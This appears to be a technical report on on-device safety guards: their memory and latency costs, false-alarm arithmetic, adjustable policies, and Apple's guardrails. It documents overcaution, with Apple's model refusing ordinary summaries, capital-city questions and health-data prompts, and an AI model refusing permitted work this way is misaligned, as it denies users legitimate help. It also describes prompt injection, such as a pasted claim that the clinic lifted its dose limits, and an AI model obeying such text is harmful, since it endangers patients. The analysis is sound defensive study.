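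File sizes are only a rough guide to the memory a guard uses when it runs. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the 4-bit Shieldstral used 1.2 to 1.5 GB at its peak, well below its file size, probably because the software leaves part of the file in storage. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) reports far higher memory use for a smaller model, a guard that checks the actions of AI agents that operate a phone's apps. The version with 2 billion parameters used 3.67 GiB at 4 bits and 3.79 GiB at 8 bits. Doubling the precision should have added about 1 GB, so the weights can't account for most of the memory. A 1.6-billion-parameter version based on a different model needed only 1.10 GiB.

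According to litert-community, iOS also limits an ordinary iPhone app to mapping about 2.1 GiB of a model file into memory at once, which rules out the 8-bit Shieldstral. An app could save memory by loading the guard only when it needs to check something, but loading the 4-bit version took 5.2 seconds.

### How long the user waits

The delay depends on what the guard checks as well as on its speed. Let G be the time before the generator's first token, A the time it takes to write the rest of the answer, and g the time the guard needs. If the guard checks only the prompt, the first words appear after

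g(prompt) + G

If it checks the complete answer, nothing appears until

G + A + g(prompt and answer)

A streaming guard also checks the prompt first, so the first words appear almost as early as with a prompt check.

Suppose a user sends a 50-token request, and the generator starts after 0.5 seconds and writes a 200-token answer at 20 tokens a second. The guard processes 56 tokens a second, as Shieldstral does on the iPhone, and its input includes 60 tokens of instructions. If the two models don't slow each other down, the times are as follows.

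| Check | First words appear | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
| LiteLMGuard, prompt only | 0.6 s | 10.6 s |
| Shieldstral-speed guard, prompt only | 2.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Shieldstral-speed guard, complete answer | 16.0 s | 16.0 s |
| Streaming guard of the same speed | 2.5 s | 12.5 s |

A 16-second blank screen would be unacceptable in a chat app, but the delay hardly matters for a feature that summarises notifications in the background, where the user isn't waiting and would never see a half-finished answer. For those features a full check is the simplest choice, and it covers both the request and the answer.

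An app without a streaming guard could run an ordinary one after every 32 tokens. In this example, the guard would make seven checks and process 1,642 tokens in total, which would take 29 seconds. The generator writes the answer in 10 seconds, so the guard would fall further and further behind unless the software saved the guard's cache between checks.

An app can also start the generator while the guard is still checking the prompt, and hold back the text until the check finishes. The first words would then appear after about 2 seconds instead of 2.5. This wastes some battery on blocked requests, and on a real phone the two models would compete for the same processor and memory.

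Agents that operate apps are harder to protect, because the guard has to approve each action before it happens. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, Zhang and colleagues measured a median of 4.7 seconds per check, compared with 5.1 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash over the internet. A task with ten actions would therefore take about 47 seconds longer with the guard on the phone. The version they timed blocked 71.4% of the actions that broke the user's instructions or the guard's policy, and interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks at least once. Gemini blocked 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%, but using it requires sending every screen, including private messages and payments, to a server.

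## False alarms when most requests are harmless

A guard model can classify nearly 98% of test requests correctly and still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks on a phone. Harmful requests are probably much rarer on a phone than in the test, so the guard has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a harmful request.

### Ten thousand requests

Nakka and colleagues measured a recall of 98.39% and a false positive rate of 2.92% for LiteLMGuard, the small prompt filter for phones, on its test questions. At those rates, if the filter checked 10,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful, it would block about 98 harmful requests and 289 harmless ones. Only about 25% of the 387 blocked requests would be harmful.

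If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = r p / [r p + f (1 − p)]

The table repeats the calculation with other values of p, and with the 8.4% false positive rate that Meta measured for the compressed Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 in English. It uses the same recall throughout. Llama Guard's recall is probably lower, but this has little effect on the results because most blocked requests are false alarms.

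| Harmful requests in 10,000 | Harmful, blocked | Harmless, blocked (2.92%) | Precision | Harmless, blocked (8.4%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,920 | 146 | 97% | 420 | 92% |
| 100 | 98 | 289 | 25% | 832 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 292 | 3% | 839 | 1% |

At the lower false positive rate, most blocks are mistakes when fewer than about 1 request in 35 is harmful, and at the higher rate the threshold is 1 in 13. If 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, a guard needs a false positive rate below 0.1% for at least half of its blocks to be correct. The true share of harmful requests on phones isn't public, and vendors that don't collect prompts may not know it either.

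A guard with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 100 harmful requests, the filter stops 98 of them and lets 97% of the harmless ones through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often false alarms interrupt people. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get about four false alarms a week at a false-positive rate of 2.92%, and about twelve at 8.4%.

LiteLMGuard's rates are uncertain. The 2.92% corresponds to 7 mistakes on 240 questions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.9%. Nakka and colleagues also don't state which label they count as positive. If it is "answerable", recall on harmful prompts is 97.08%, the false positive rate is 1.61%, and precision with 100 harmful requests rises to 38%, so most blocked requests are still harmless.

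The measured false positive rate also depends on the test questions. The harmless ones concern the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, so they are probably harder to classify than a message about dinner plans. The average false positive rate may therefore be lower for ordinary messages, but it could be much higher in an app for crime victims or nurses.

### Checking twice

Many systems check both the request and the answer, and either check can stop a harmless exchange. If each has a false positive rate f and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

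1 − (1 − f)²

For f = 2.92%, this is about 5.75%, which raises the number of blocked exchanges among the 9,900 harmless requests from 289 to about 570. On the same assumption, the second check catches one or two more of the 100 harmful requests.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A harmless question about overdoses leads to an answer about overdoses, and a guard that misjudges one may well misjudge the other. The combined rate would then be closer to 2.92%, but the second check would catch fewer of the harmful requests that the first missed. The calculation also leaves out harmful answers to harmless requests, which only an output check can catch.

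Checking an unfinished answer repeatedly also raises the false positive rate. Seven independent checks would give a rate of 18.7%. The real increase should be much smaller because successive checks mostly read the same text, but a developer who tests the guard only on complete answers won't detect it.

### Moving the threshold

The next table roughly estimates how many more harmful requests a guard misses when a developer raises its threshold to reduce false alarms. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to reproduce LiteLMGuard's measured rates (a d′ of about 4). As before, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful.

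| False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | 0.4 | 832 | 11% |
| 2.92% | 1.6 | 289 | 25% |
| 1% | 4.4 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 10 | 89% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2.92% to 1% spares 190 harmless requests and lets through about three more harmful ones. That is worthwhile unless a miss does more than roughly 70 times as much damage as a false alarm. Lowering the rate further to 0.1% spares another 89 harmless requests but lets through 13 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 7 times as much damage. If just 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, both ratios would be about ten times higher, which would strengthen the case for a high threshold.

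A single threshold for all policies works poorly because some missed content does much more damage than others. A missed insult may do less damage than several false alarms, while missed instructions for a weapon could do far more than thousands of them. A guard that scores each policy separately, as ShieldGemma does, lets the developer set a strict threshold for weapons and a looser one for swearing.

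Real guards may catch fewer harmful requests at a given false positive rate than the bell curves imply. In Na's tests, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, it would block about 45 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its blocks would still be mistakes.

### Guardrail errors on Apple devices

Since June 2025, app developers have complained on Apple's forums that the language model in its operating systems won't process ordinary text. The complaints show what kinds of harmless text cause problems but not how often, because people post when a request fails and rarely count the ones that worked.

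The posts describe both over-blocking and over-refusal, but only the over-blocking is evidence about guards. Apple's system reports over-blocking as guardrail errors and over-refusal as refusals. An Apple engineer explained in a question session at the company's 2026 developer conference that guardrail errors come from a separate moderation model and refusals come from the generator. The session is transcribed in WWDC Index's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), and Gubarenko's notes on it, *WWDC26* (2026), give the same account.

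A single word or name seems to trigger some guardrail errors. In *FoundationModels Content Sanitizer Blocking Legitimate Text Processing* (2025), a developer reported that the safety check rejected the file name F_SEEL_SEX1S.wav, which refers to a microphone called the SEX1S. During the iOS 27 beta, the developer of a snooker app wrote in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the request "Tell me about Judd Trump" caused an error, presumably because the player shares a surname with the US president. A more permissive guardrail setting solved the problem for plain text but not for guided generation, in which the model fills in fixed fields such as a player's name and nationality. The app needed those fields to display its player cards.

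The worst reports concern the third beta of iOS 26, in July 2025. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a developer asked the same six questions about New York and Sweden, such as whether the people are friendly. Five of the six passed for New York, and all six failed for Sweden. Another developer found that the model refused to name the capital of France but would answer for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. Apple's own sample travel app stopped working until developers removed an example trip to Japan from its prompt. One participant in the same discussion estimated that about 10% of requests produced guardrail errors before this version and 100% did after it.

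Apple replied that the fourth beta fixed many of these errors, and developers confirmed that questions about capitals worked again. The errors almost certainly came from a bug in test software, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the finished guard is. But they show that one faulty update to a shared guard can disrupt many apps whose developers changed nothing.

Other complaints involve text that really is about something unpleasant. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers described errors on mainstream political news, reports of deaths, and a private journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. A developer building a camping assistant reported errors on more than half of all prompts, including questions about purifying water. These cases are harder to fix than a false alarm over a microphone's name, because the guard has to distinguish describing harm from encouraging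 it. They also suggest that false alarm rates vary widely between apps, so a guard with a low average rate could still be unusable for a news app.

The problem continued after the beta versions. According to *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, users of a published app began complaining around the release of iOS 26.5 that its AI feature was failing. The developer found that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier now produced guardrail errors.

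A guardrail error can appear even when no classifier has misjudged a prompt. In *Reply to Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, the error appeared on a simulated device because the software couldn't find the safety model's files. Blocking every request when the guard is missing is a sensible default, but someone counting error messages would mistake these blocks for false alarms.

### Refusals by the model

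A model may still refuse a request after the guard lets the text through. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer of a news app reported that the permissive setting stopped the guardrail errors, but the model still often declined to summarise articles, once on the grounds that the article was "biased and opinionated". An Apple engineer warned that the model's explanations for its refusals are unreliable. The engineer added that software can't always tell a plain-text refusal from an answer, and that apps can catch refusals as errors only with guided generation. A guard is easier to build around in this respect because its verdict reaches the app as an error, whereas the app might show a plain-text refusal as a summary.

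Complaints about refusals increased after iOS 26.4. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, the developer of a web research app reported that even the topic "MIT Innovation" now got an apology instead of an answer. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a developer reported that one app's refusal rate rose from nearly zero before the update to roughly 30% after it. About 80% of the refused requests succeeded when the app retried them with slightly more randomness. Retrying helps harmless apps, but it might also let borderline harmful requests through.

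*Foundation Models* contains a similar report about the iOS 27 beta. A health app that summarises users' own glucose and menstrual data had worked since early 2026, but in the second beta the model refused every prompt. The prompts passed the guardrail under the permissive setting, so the developer blamed the new model. The developer of a journaling app replied that their app was also having trouble with refusals in the beta, although the same code worked on iOS 26.

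A lightly tuned generator would avoid false alarms like these refusals. In a layered system, they add to the guard's own false alarms. If the guard wrongly blocks 3% of harmless requests and the model refuses 5% of the rest, nearly 8% of harmless requests fail.

### Apple's replies

In 2025, an Apple employee apologised on the forum and wrote that the company was working to reduce false positives. The employee suggested the permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news. They also asked developers to send in prompts that failed, along with the device's language and region. Language and region influence the guardrails, so the same harmless sentence could pass in one region and fail in another. For refusals after the 26.4 update, Apple advised developers to give the model a clear role in the instructions, such as a newsroom expert who helps people understand articles.

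Apple's main public statement on false positives came at the 2026 conference. In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a presenter told developers that the company had adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and was improving them further in iOS 27. When someone in the question session asked about journal entries on grief, an engineer said Apple had trained the guardrails intensively on many datasets and that false positives "should be way down". Neither gave a false-positive rate from before or after the changes.

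Apple's statement and the complaints about 26.4 can both be true, because Apple was describing the guardrails and most of those complaints concern refusals by the model. A company that measures the two separately could see its guard improve while a larger share of harmless requests fails. But the reports from 26.5 and the snooker app do concern guardrails, so some false alarms remained after the first round of adjustments.

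### How people react to a block

The wording of a refusal has a large effect on how people judge it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot exchanges each, for a total of 3,840. Every request came with an assigned motive. A participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or as someone looking for jokes to offend a particular group. GPT-4o had written five kinds of answer in advance:

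- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal with an offer of help on a safer topic;
- a partial answer, with general information but no details that someone could act on;
- a full answer.

Participants preferred full answers, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Flat refusals received the worst ratings. Giving a reason for the refusal helped somewhat, mainly by making the system seem more transparent. Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Whether the answer matched the participant's expectations mattered most, and the assigned motive made almost no difference.

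The participants were playing a role and lost nothing when a chatbot refused, so the study may understate the annoyance of someone whose own diary entry fails. It also tested written refusals, not a guard's error messages, though a guard's stock refusal is nearly identical to the study's flat refusal. Some blocks give the user even less information. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 2% of cases a safety filter returned only an error, which they call in some ways a "maximally bare refusal".

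The pure design is at a disadvantage here because a guard can't write a partial answer, and a lightly tuned generator may not write a good one even with an extra instruction. A safety-tuned generator could write a good one, but so far few do. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that the models used partial answers less often than any other kind of refusal.

A guard does give the developer control over the tone of refusals. Li and colleagues found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, and warn that such wording can make people feel ashamed or provoked when the subject is sensitive. With a guard, the developer of a grief journal can write one neutral message for every user whose entry is blocked.

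An app can explain a block, though, only if it knows the reason. Llama Guard returns a category code, but the guardrail errors that developers quote from Apple's system give only a general warning that the text may contain sensitive or unsafe content. The developer of one sec, an app that helps people spend less time on social media, described the consequences in *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*. Many of its users struggle with their mental health, so the app uses the model to assess whether a user seems to be in deep distress and, if so, shows a banner with crisis support. When messages from people in distress trigger the guardrail, as they often do, the app gets an error instead of an assessment and doesn't show the banner. The developer asked for more specific errors, and Apple replied that its team was investigating.

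## Guard policies that can be changed and refusals trained into weights

A clinic's app that answers patients' questions about their medicines has to discuss drug doses, which many safety policies restrict as medical advice. The developer may want to relax that one rule and keep the rest. How much work this takes depends on whether the rule is in a guard model's policy or trained into the language model's weights.

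### Relaxing one rule

If the generator learned to refuse dose questions during safety-tuning, someone has to retrain it to change that. The new training examples must include ordinary dose questions with good answers and requests the model should still refuse, such as one for a lethal dose. The training may take only a few hours, as ThinkSafe's did. Retesting probably takes longer, because a change to the weights can affect any answer, including summaries and emails unrelated to medicine. Every phone then has to download the new weights, about 0.75 GB for a generator with 3 billion weights at 2 bits each.

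Adapters add to the work, because anyone who trained one for the old weights has to test it on the new ones and probably retrain it. The clinic could put its own rule in an adapter, which is a much smaller download than a full set of weights but still requires examples, training and tests.

With a guard, the change may take one line in a settings file, but a guard can only block. If the generator itself refuses questions about doses, permitting them in the guard has no effect, as the news app's developer found with Apple's permissive setting. Adding a restriction is easier because the guard can enforce it whatever the generator writes. The clinic therefore benefits from an adjustable guard only if its generator is lightly tuned, or at least answers questions about doses.

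### Categories and severity levels

The simplest policy change is to switch off a category. Llama Guard 3 reports medical advice under code S6, and the clinic's app could ignore that code while still blocking the others. This is predictable because the guard's output stays the same and only the app's response changes. Deleting S6 from the list in the guard's prompt is less predictable, because the result depends on whether the guard follows the shorter list.

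Either way, disabling S6 is a crude fix. The category also covers financial and legal advice, so the clinic would permit those too. And the guard may still flag a question about overdoses under S11 (self-harm).

A developer can also set how severe content must be before the app blocks it. Severity differs from ShieldGemma's probability score, since a guard can be certain that a text contains a very mild insult. Windows lets developers set severity levels, and Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label serves a similar purpose. Neither helps the clinic much, because a safe dose and a dangerous one may differ by a single digit, and a looser setting for medical advice would let through other doubtful advice along with the doses.

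OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the limits of such settings. A traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples. If the labels didn't distinguish a patient's prescribed dose from other medical advice, changing a switch or threshold later can't make the classifier distinguish them.

### Writing the policy in the guard's prompt

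OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as text, together with the message to classify, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The clinic could write that the app may explain the usual dose of a prescribed medicine but may not help anyone take a harmful amount. If the guard then blocked questions about missed doses, the developer could read its reasoning and add a sentence about them to the policy.

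The model is better at this than general models of the same size, but far from perfect. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every verdict was right. The version with about 20 billion parameters scored 43.6%, and the general model it came from scored 32.1%. This scoring is strict, since a model that was right 92% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score only 43%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so training a classifier may work better for a policy that rarely changes.

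Like Apple's image filter, gpt-oss-safeguard might follow instructions in the message it is checking. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the model output a phrase that the system message forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the general model. The result is concerning, although this was a chat test and OpenAI doesn't intend the guard to be used for chat.

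Both versions are far too large for a phone. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model page lists them at 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The smaller one uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. At 4 bits each, 21 billion weights take up 10.5 GB, fourteen times as much as the 3-billion-parameter generator. According to the model card, as quoted by the technology news site TechInformed, the smaller version fits on graphics processors with 16 GB of memory. The written reasoning also takes time. OpenAI runs smaller classifiers first to decide which content needs the slower check, but in some recent launches safety reasoning still used as much as 16% of total computing.

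Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, brings a similar idea to phones. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that the same text can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform, so developers should write the policy as a question. litert-community measured about 1.8 seconds per answer on an iPhone 17 Pro for a short prompt and recommends asking one question per call, so checking ten rules would take about 18 seconds. Saving the guard's cache would help little. The question comes before the message in the prompt, so the guard has to process the message again for each question.

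The phone version of Shieldstral also can't fit long policies, because its limit is 4,096 tokens. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared four moderation policies. The shortest, from the social network Bluesky, had 3,014 words, and Meta's had 26,298. At roughly 1.4 tokens per word, Bluesky's policy alone would fill the limit.

### Whether small guards follow new policies

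Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, built guards for rules that have little to do with ordinary safety categories, such as "Do not give discounts". They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies, which they paired with simulated conversations that followed or broke them. Their test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. Its policies contain 13.8 rules on average and up to 91. Some permit what other policies forbid, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, which is close to the clinic's problem.

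The table shows F1 on DynaBench and the average over six ordinary safety tests.

| | DynaBench | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.131 | 0.721 |
| WildGuard | 0.209 | 0.800 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.382 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.701 | 0.769 |
| DynaGuard, 1.7 billion | 0.652 | 0.795 |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion | 0.720 | 0.790 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 0.731 | 0.811 |

The guards with fixed categories did badly, even though Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard an extra category for breaking the supplied rules. DynaGuard did much better at sizes that could fit on a phone. Most of the difference comes from the training data. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.333 on DynaBench after training on safety data alone and 0.754 after training on the varied policies.

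DynaGuard can also explain which rule an answer broke, so that the generator can try again. With this feedback, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Using Llama Guard 3 instead gave no improvement. An app could use the same method to repair an answer instead of blocking it, but it would have to generate the answer twice.

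Guards as small as 0.6 billion parameters can learn some of this. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions, and trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on them. This raised F1 by 0.18 on DynaBench and by 0.61 on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether guards can tell when agents' actions on websites break given rules. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the original guard scored at most 0.40 on PolicyGuardBench. Performance on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed.

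A guard that scores well on unfamiliar rules might still be recognizing conversations that look like violations without checking which rules are in force. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and running the guard again. The correct verdict was now "safe", but the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard gave it in only 36% of cases. An ordinary Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The Qwen model's performance may look better than it is, because the model flagged few violations in the first place.

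When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, DynaGuard classified almost everything as safe, so it was not simply falling back on built-in categories either. It apparently needs some rules before it flags anything, but its verdict often doesn't depend on a particular one. Shuffling the rules also lowered its accuracy on another test from 81.7% to 74.2%. A developer who edits one rule in a long list should therefore retest the others.

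This is a problem for the clinic, which wants to delete a rule. The researchers' own 4-billion-parameter guard, LPG, is trained on shuffled lists of rules and has to name the rule that a message breaks. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled policies and deleted rules, LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, while the DynaGuard models with 8 and 4 billion parameters scored 71.8% and 59.5%. LPG matches a guard twice its size, but it gets more than a quarter of these cases wrong, and its training data included DynaBench policies.

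Shieldstral's question format avoids part of the problem, because the app can drop the question about medical advice. The guard still has to answer the other questions correctly. *Shieldstral* tests this with pairs of similar harms, such as asking whether a text about kidnapping describes physical violence. The guard's F1 is 0.913, close to the 0.941 of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

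F1 can hide a high false-positive rate. One version of Shieldstral from an earlier stage of training scored 0.844 on a separate validation set, but its precision and recall imply that it wrongly answered yes for about half of the items that didn't match the question. Merging it with two other versions reduced this to about 12%. Mistral made both the guard and the test, and most of the harms in the test have a rough counterpart in the training data. The test result is therefore good evidence that Shieldstral can tell familiar harms apart, but weaker evidence that it can apply a clinic's new rule.

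In an independent test with a real policy, Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found 2.7% of them harmful. They then tested two guards and the general models those guards were built from.

| | Posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 11.5% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 0.44 |
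| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 0.13 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 0.35 |

Supplying the policy helped Llama Guard 4, but Llama 4, the general model, followed it better. Shieldstral caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged about a third of all posts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both guards, because Llama 4 is much larger than Llama Guard 4, and the researchers appear to have given the whole policy at once to Shieldstral, which works best with one question at a time. Many posts also contained images. Even so, safety training seems to have made both guards worse at applying someone else's rules.

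The wording of the policy also matters. When Majumdar and colleagues gave general models detailed rules and exceptions instead of just category names, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts and their F1 rose by up to 25%. The clinic should therefore write down what patients may ask as well as what they may not.

Training on a single policy can leave a guard unable to follow any other. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an image guard on the policy at one end of a five-step scale. The guard then labelled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a test that would catch this failure by pairing the same image with two policies that require opposite verdicts. The clinic can do the same with text by running each dose question under the old and new policies. The verdict should change for those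 questions and for nothing else.

### LionGuard 2, a guard for Singapore

A guard that can't follow a new policy may still take little compute to retrain. Singapore's government technology agency built such a guard, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), for the country's mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from the others. An OpenAI embedding model first converts each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small network then classifies them. The network has 0.85 million parameters and takes up 3.2 MB.

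The categories follow the agency's rules, and four of the six have two levels of severity. For self-harm, the first level is thinking about it and the second is acting on it. The network estimates the probability that a text reaches each level, and the probability for the second level can never exceed that for the first. An app could show a helpline number at the first level and block only at the second.

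For training data, the researchers collected comments from Singaporean forums and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite some as requests to a chatbot. A comment calling someone's advice garbage became "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?" Three language models labelled the texts, and the researchers kept only those all three agreed on. This left 26,207 texts, a tiny fraction of what Shieldstral used.

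LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 0.881 on a Singlish test, compared with 0.552 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The local data made the difference, as training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.803, compared with 0.453 for public English data alone. The guard was weaker outside its speciality, scoring 0.666 on Tamil, behind several competitors, and 0.705 on the English OpenAI Moderation test, where Llama Guard 3 scored 0.822.

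In an early trial, training the small network took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on the same data took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics processor and improved F1 on Singlish from 0.858 to 0.898. Retraining, which OpenAI and Mistral cite as a drawback of fixed categories, takes little time or computing power for a guard this small. Most of the work in changing a rule is relabelling the examples, and language models can do much of that.

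LionGuard 2 doesn't run on a phone as built, because it has to send every text to OpenAI for embedding. Replacing OpenAI's model with ones that anyone can download lowered F1 on Singlish to between 0.446 and 0.614. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models, which reached 0.673. The 3.2 MB network would fit on any phone, but most of the language ability is in the embedding model, and a good local replacement would need more memory.

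### The case for refusals in the weights

Developers can configure an adjustable guard wrongly. Some of Shieldstral's training questions are reversed, such as whether an image is safe from violence, so "yes" can mean that the content is harmless. If the clinic's developer asked whether a message was suitable for patients, and the app blocked every "yes", it would block the harmless messages and let the harmful ones through. A developer can also set a threshold too high, check the request but not the answer, or leave the guard out.

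Refusals trained into the weights avoid these mistakes because every app that uses the model gets them, even if its developer knows nothing about safety. The vendor can test the model once before release, but it can't test every policy that thousands of developers might write. Refusals in the weights also work on phones that don't have enough memory for a second model.

Refusals trained into weights are only roughly the same everywhere. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the system prompt changes how often a model refuses, and an adapter can change it too. In any case, the clinic doesn't want uniform behaviour.

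Hardly any app needs instructions for making a chemical weapon, so a vendor loses little by training the generator to refuse them. Medical doses, swearing and political news are acceptable in some apps but not in others, so a guard is better suited to enforcing rules about them. A guard also suits rules that the vendor expects to revise. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model, which would be slow if each revision required retraining.

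### Generators that accept a safety policy

A developer could also train the generator to follow whatever safety policy it receives. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) calls such a policy a "safety config", a written description of what the model may and may not produce. The developer places it in the system prompt. Because the model has learned to follow these descriptions in general, the developer can add a rule by editing the text, without retraining the model.

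The researchers added a policy and a few example answers to the prompts of models without the special training, and found that this was not enough for complex policies. One of these models had learned to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the added text made it follow the policies less well. Writing good examples for every policy also takes work, and the model has to process them with each request.

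A generator like this could be better than a guard for the clinic. It could explain the usual dose, decline to give a lethal one and suggest calling a pharmacist in one answer, and the phone would need only one model in memory.

But the model would then have to follow the policy even when the user's text contradicts it, and small models such as the smallest Gemma 4 often fail to prioritize the system prompt over the user's text. If a patient pasted in a message claiming that the clinic had lifted its limits, the model might state the lethal dose, and without a separate guard, nothing would check its answer.

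## Apple Intelligence: trained models, guardrails and filter files

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, runs on a generator that Apple trained to refuse some requests and to handle sensitive subjects with care. Separate guard models and word lists check the text going in and out. Apple has described how it builds most of these layers, but gives few figures on how well any of them works alone.

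### Safety in the generator's training

Apple (2025) began its safety work with the training data, filtering out certain kinds of personal information, profanity and unsafe material for its 2025 model of about 3 billion parameters. A model trained on few instructions for crimes is less likely to produce them. But data filters, like guards, can discard too much. When Apple selected web pages for quality, it relied less on "overly aggressive heuristic rules" and used models to assess more of the text, which let it keep more informative pages.

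Apple then fine-tuned the model on human-written and synthetic example answers, and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. The safety part of this work, which Apple calls multilingual post-training alignment, draws on a taxonomy of sensitive content. According to Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI*, the taxonomy has 12 main categories and 51 subcategories. One main category covers hate speech, stereotypes and slurs.

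Human evaluators preferred the model to the version without reinforcement learning by a ratio of 16 to 9. That result covers all the goals of the training together, so it doesn't show how much the safety part reduced performance. In Apple's comparisons with other companies' models, the model did well against Qwen-2.5-3B in every language and was competitive with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B in English. Those models had probably had safety training too, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect either.

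Apple found that storing most of the weights at 2 bits lowered its model's result on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, by about 4.6%, even after it trained an adapter to recover lost quality. The result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 1.5%. The MGSM loss is in the same range as the largest reasoning losses that safety-tuning caused in small Qwen models. A company that accepts such a loss to save memory has little reason to leave out safety-tuning to avoid losing a point or two.

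Other adapters specialise the model for particular features, such as one that turns a photo of a flyer into a calendar event. Apple includes safety examples in the adapters' training data. This is probably necessary, because training on a narrow task can weaken refusals that a model learned earlier.

Apple also tests each feature separately from the model, partly to see whether ordinary mistakes do more harm when the text is sensitive. A wrong detail in a summary matters more if the message is about a death. Apple had reason to check because, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, it turned off summaries for news apps earlier in 2025 after some summaries proved false.

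### The guard models

Apple calls its guard models guardrails. In 2025 it trained them further on language-specific data while keeping what it calls a multilingual adapter, so they are probably small language models with a safety adapter.

When a simulated device can't find the files for Apple's safety model, the error message lists the model as com.apple.fm.language.instruct_300m.safety. If "300m" means 300 million parameters, the guard is a tenth the size of the generator. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up 0.15 GB, about a third as much as Meta's compressed Llama Guard. The operating system supplies the guard, so every app can use the same copy. Apple therefore seems to avoid most of the memory use that makes a full-sized guard hard to justify inside a single app.

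Language is a bigger difficulty for a guard this small. Apple's 2025 models support 15 languages, and its 2026 evaluations cover 25. One of the additions is Hindi, in which Llama Guard 3-1B does much worse than in English. Apple extends its safety tests to new languages with machine translation and synthetic examples, which native speakers refine. People in each region then red-team the features by trying to provoke harmful answers.

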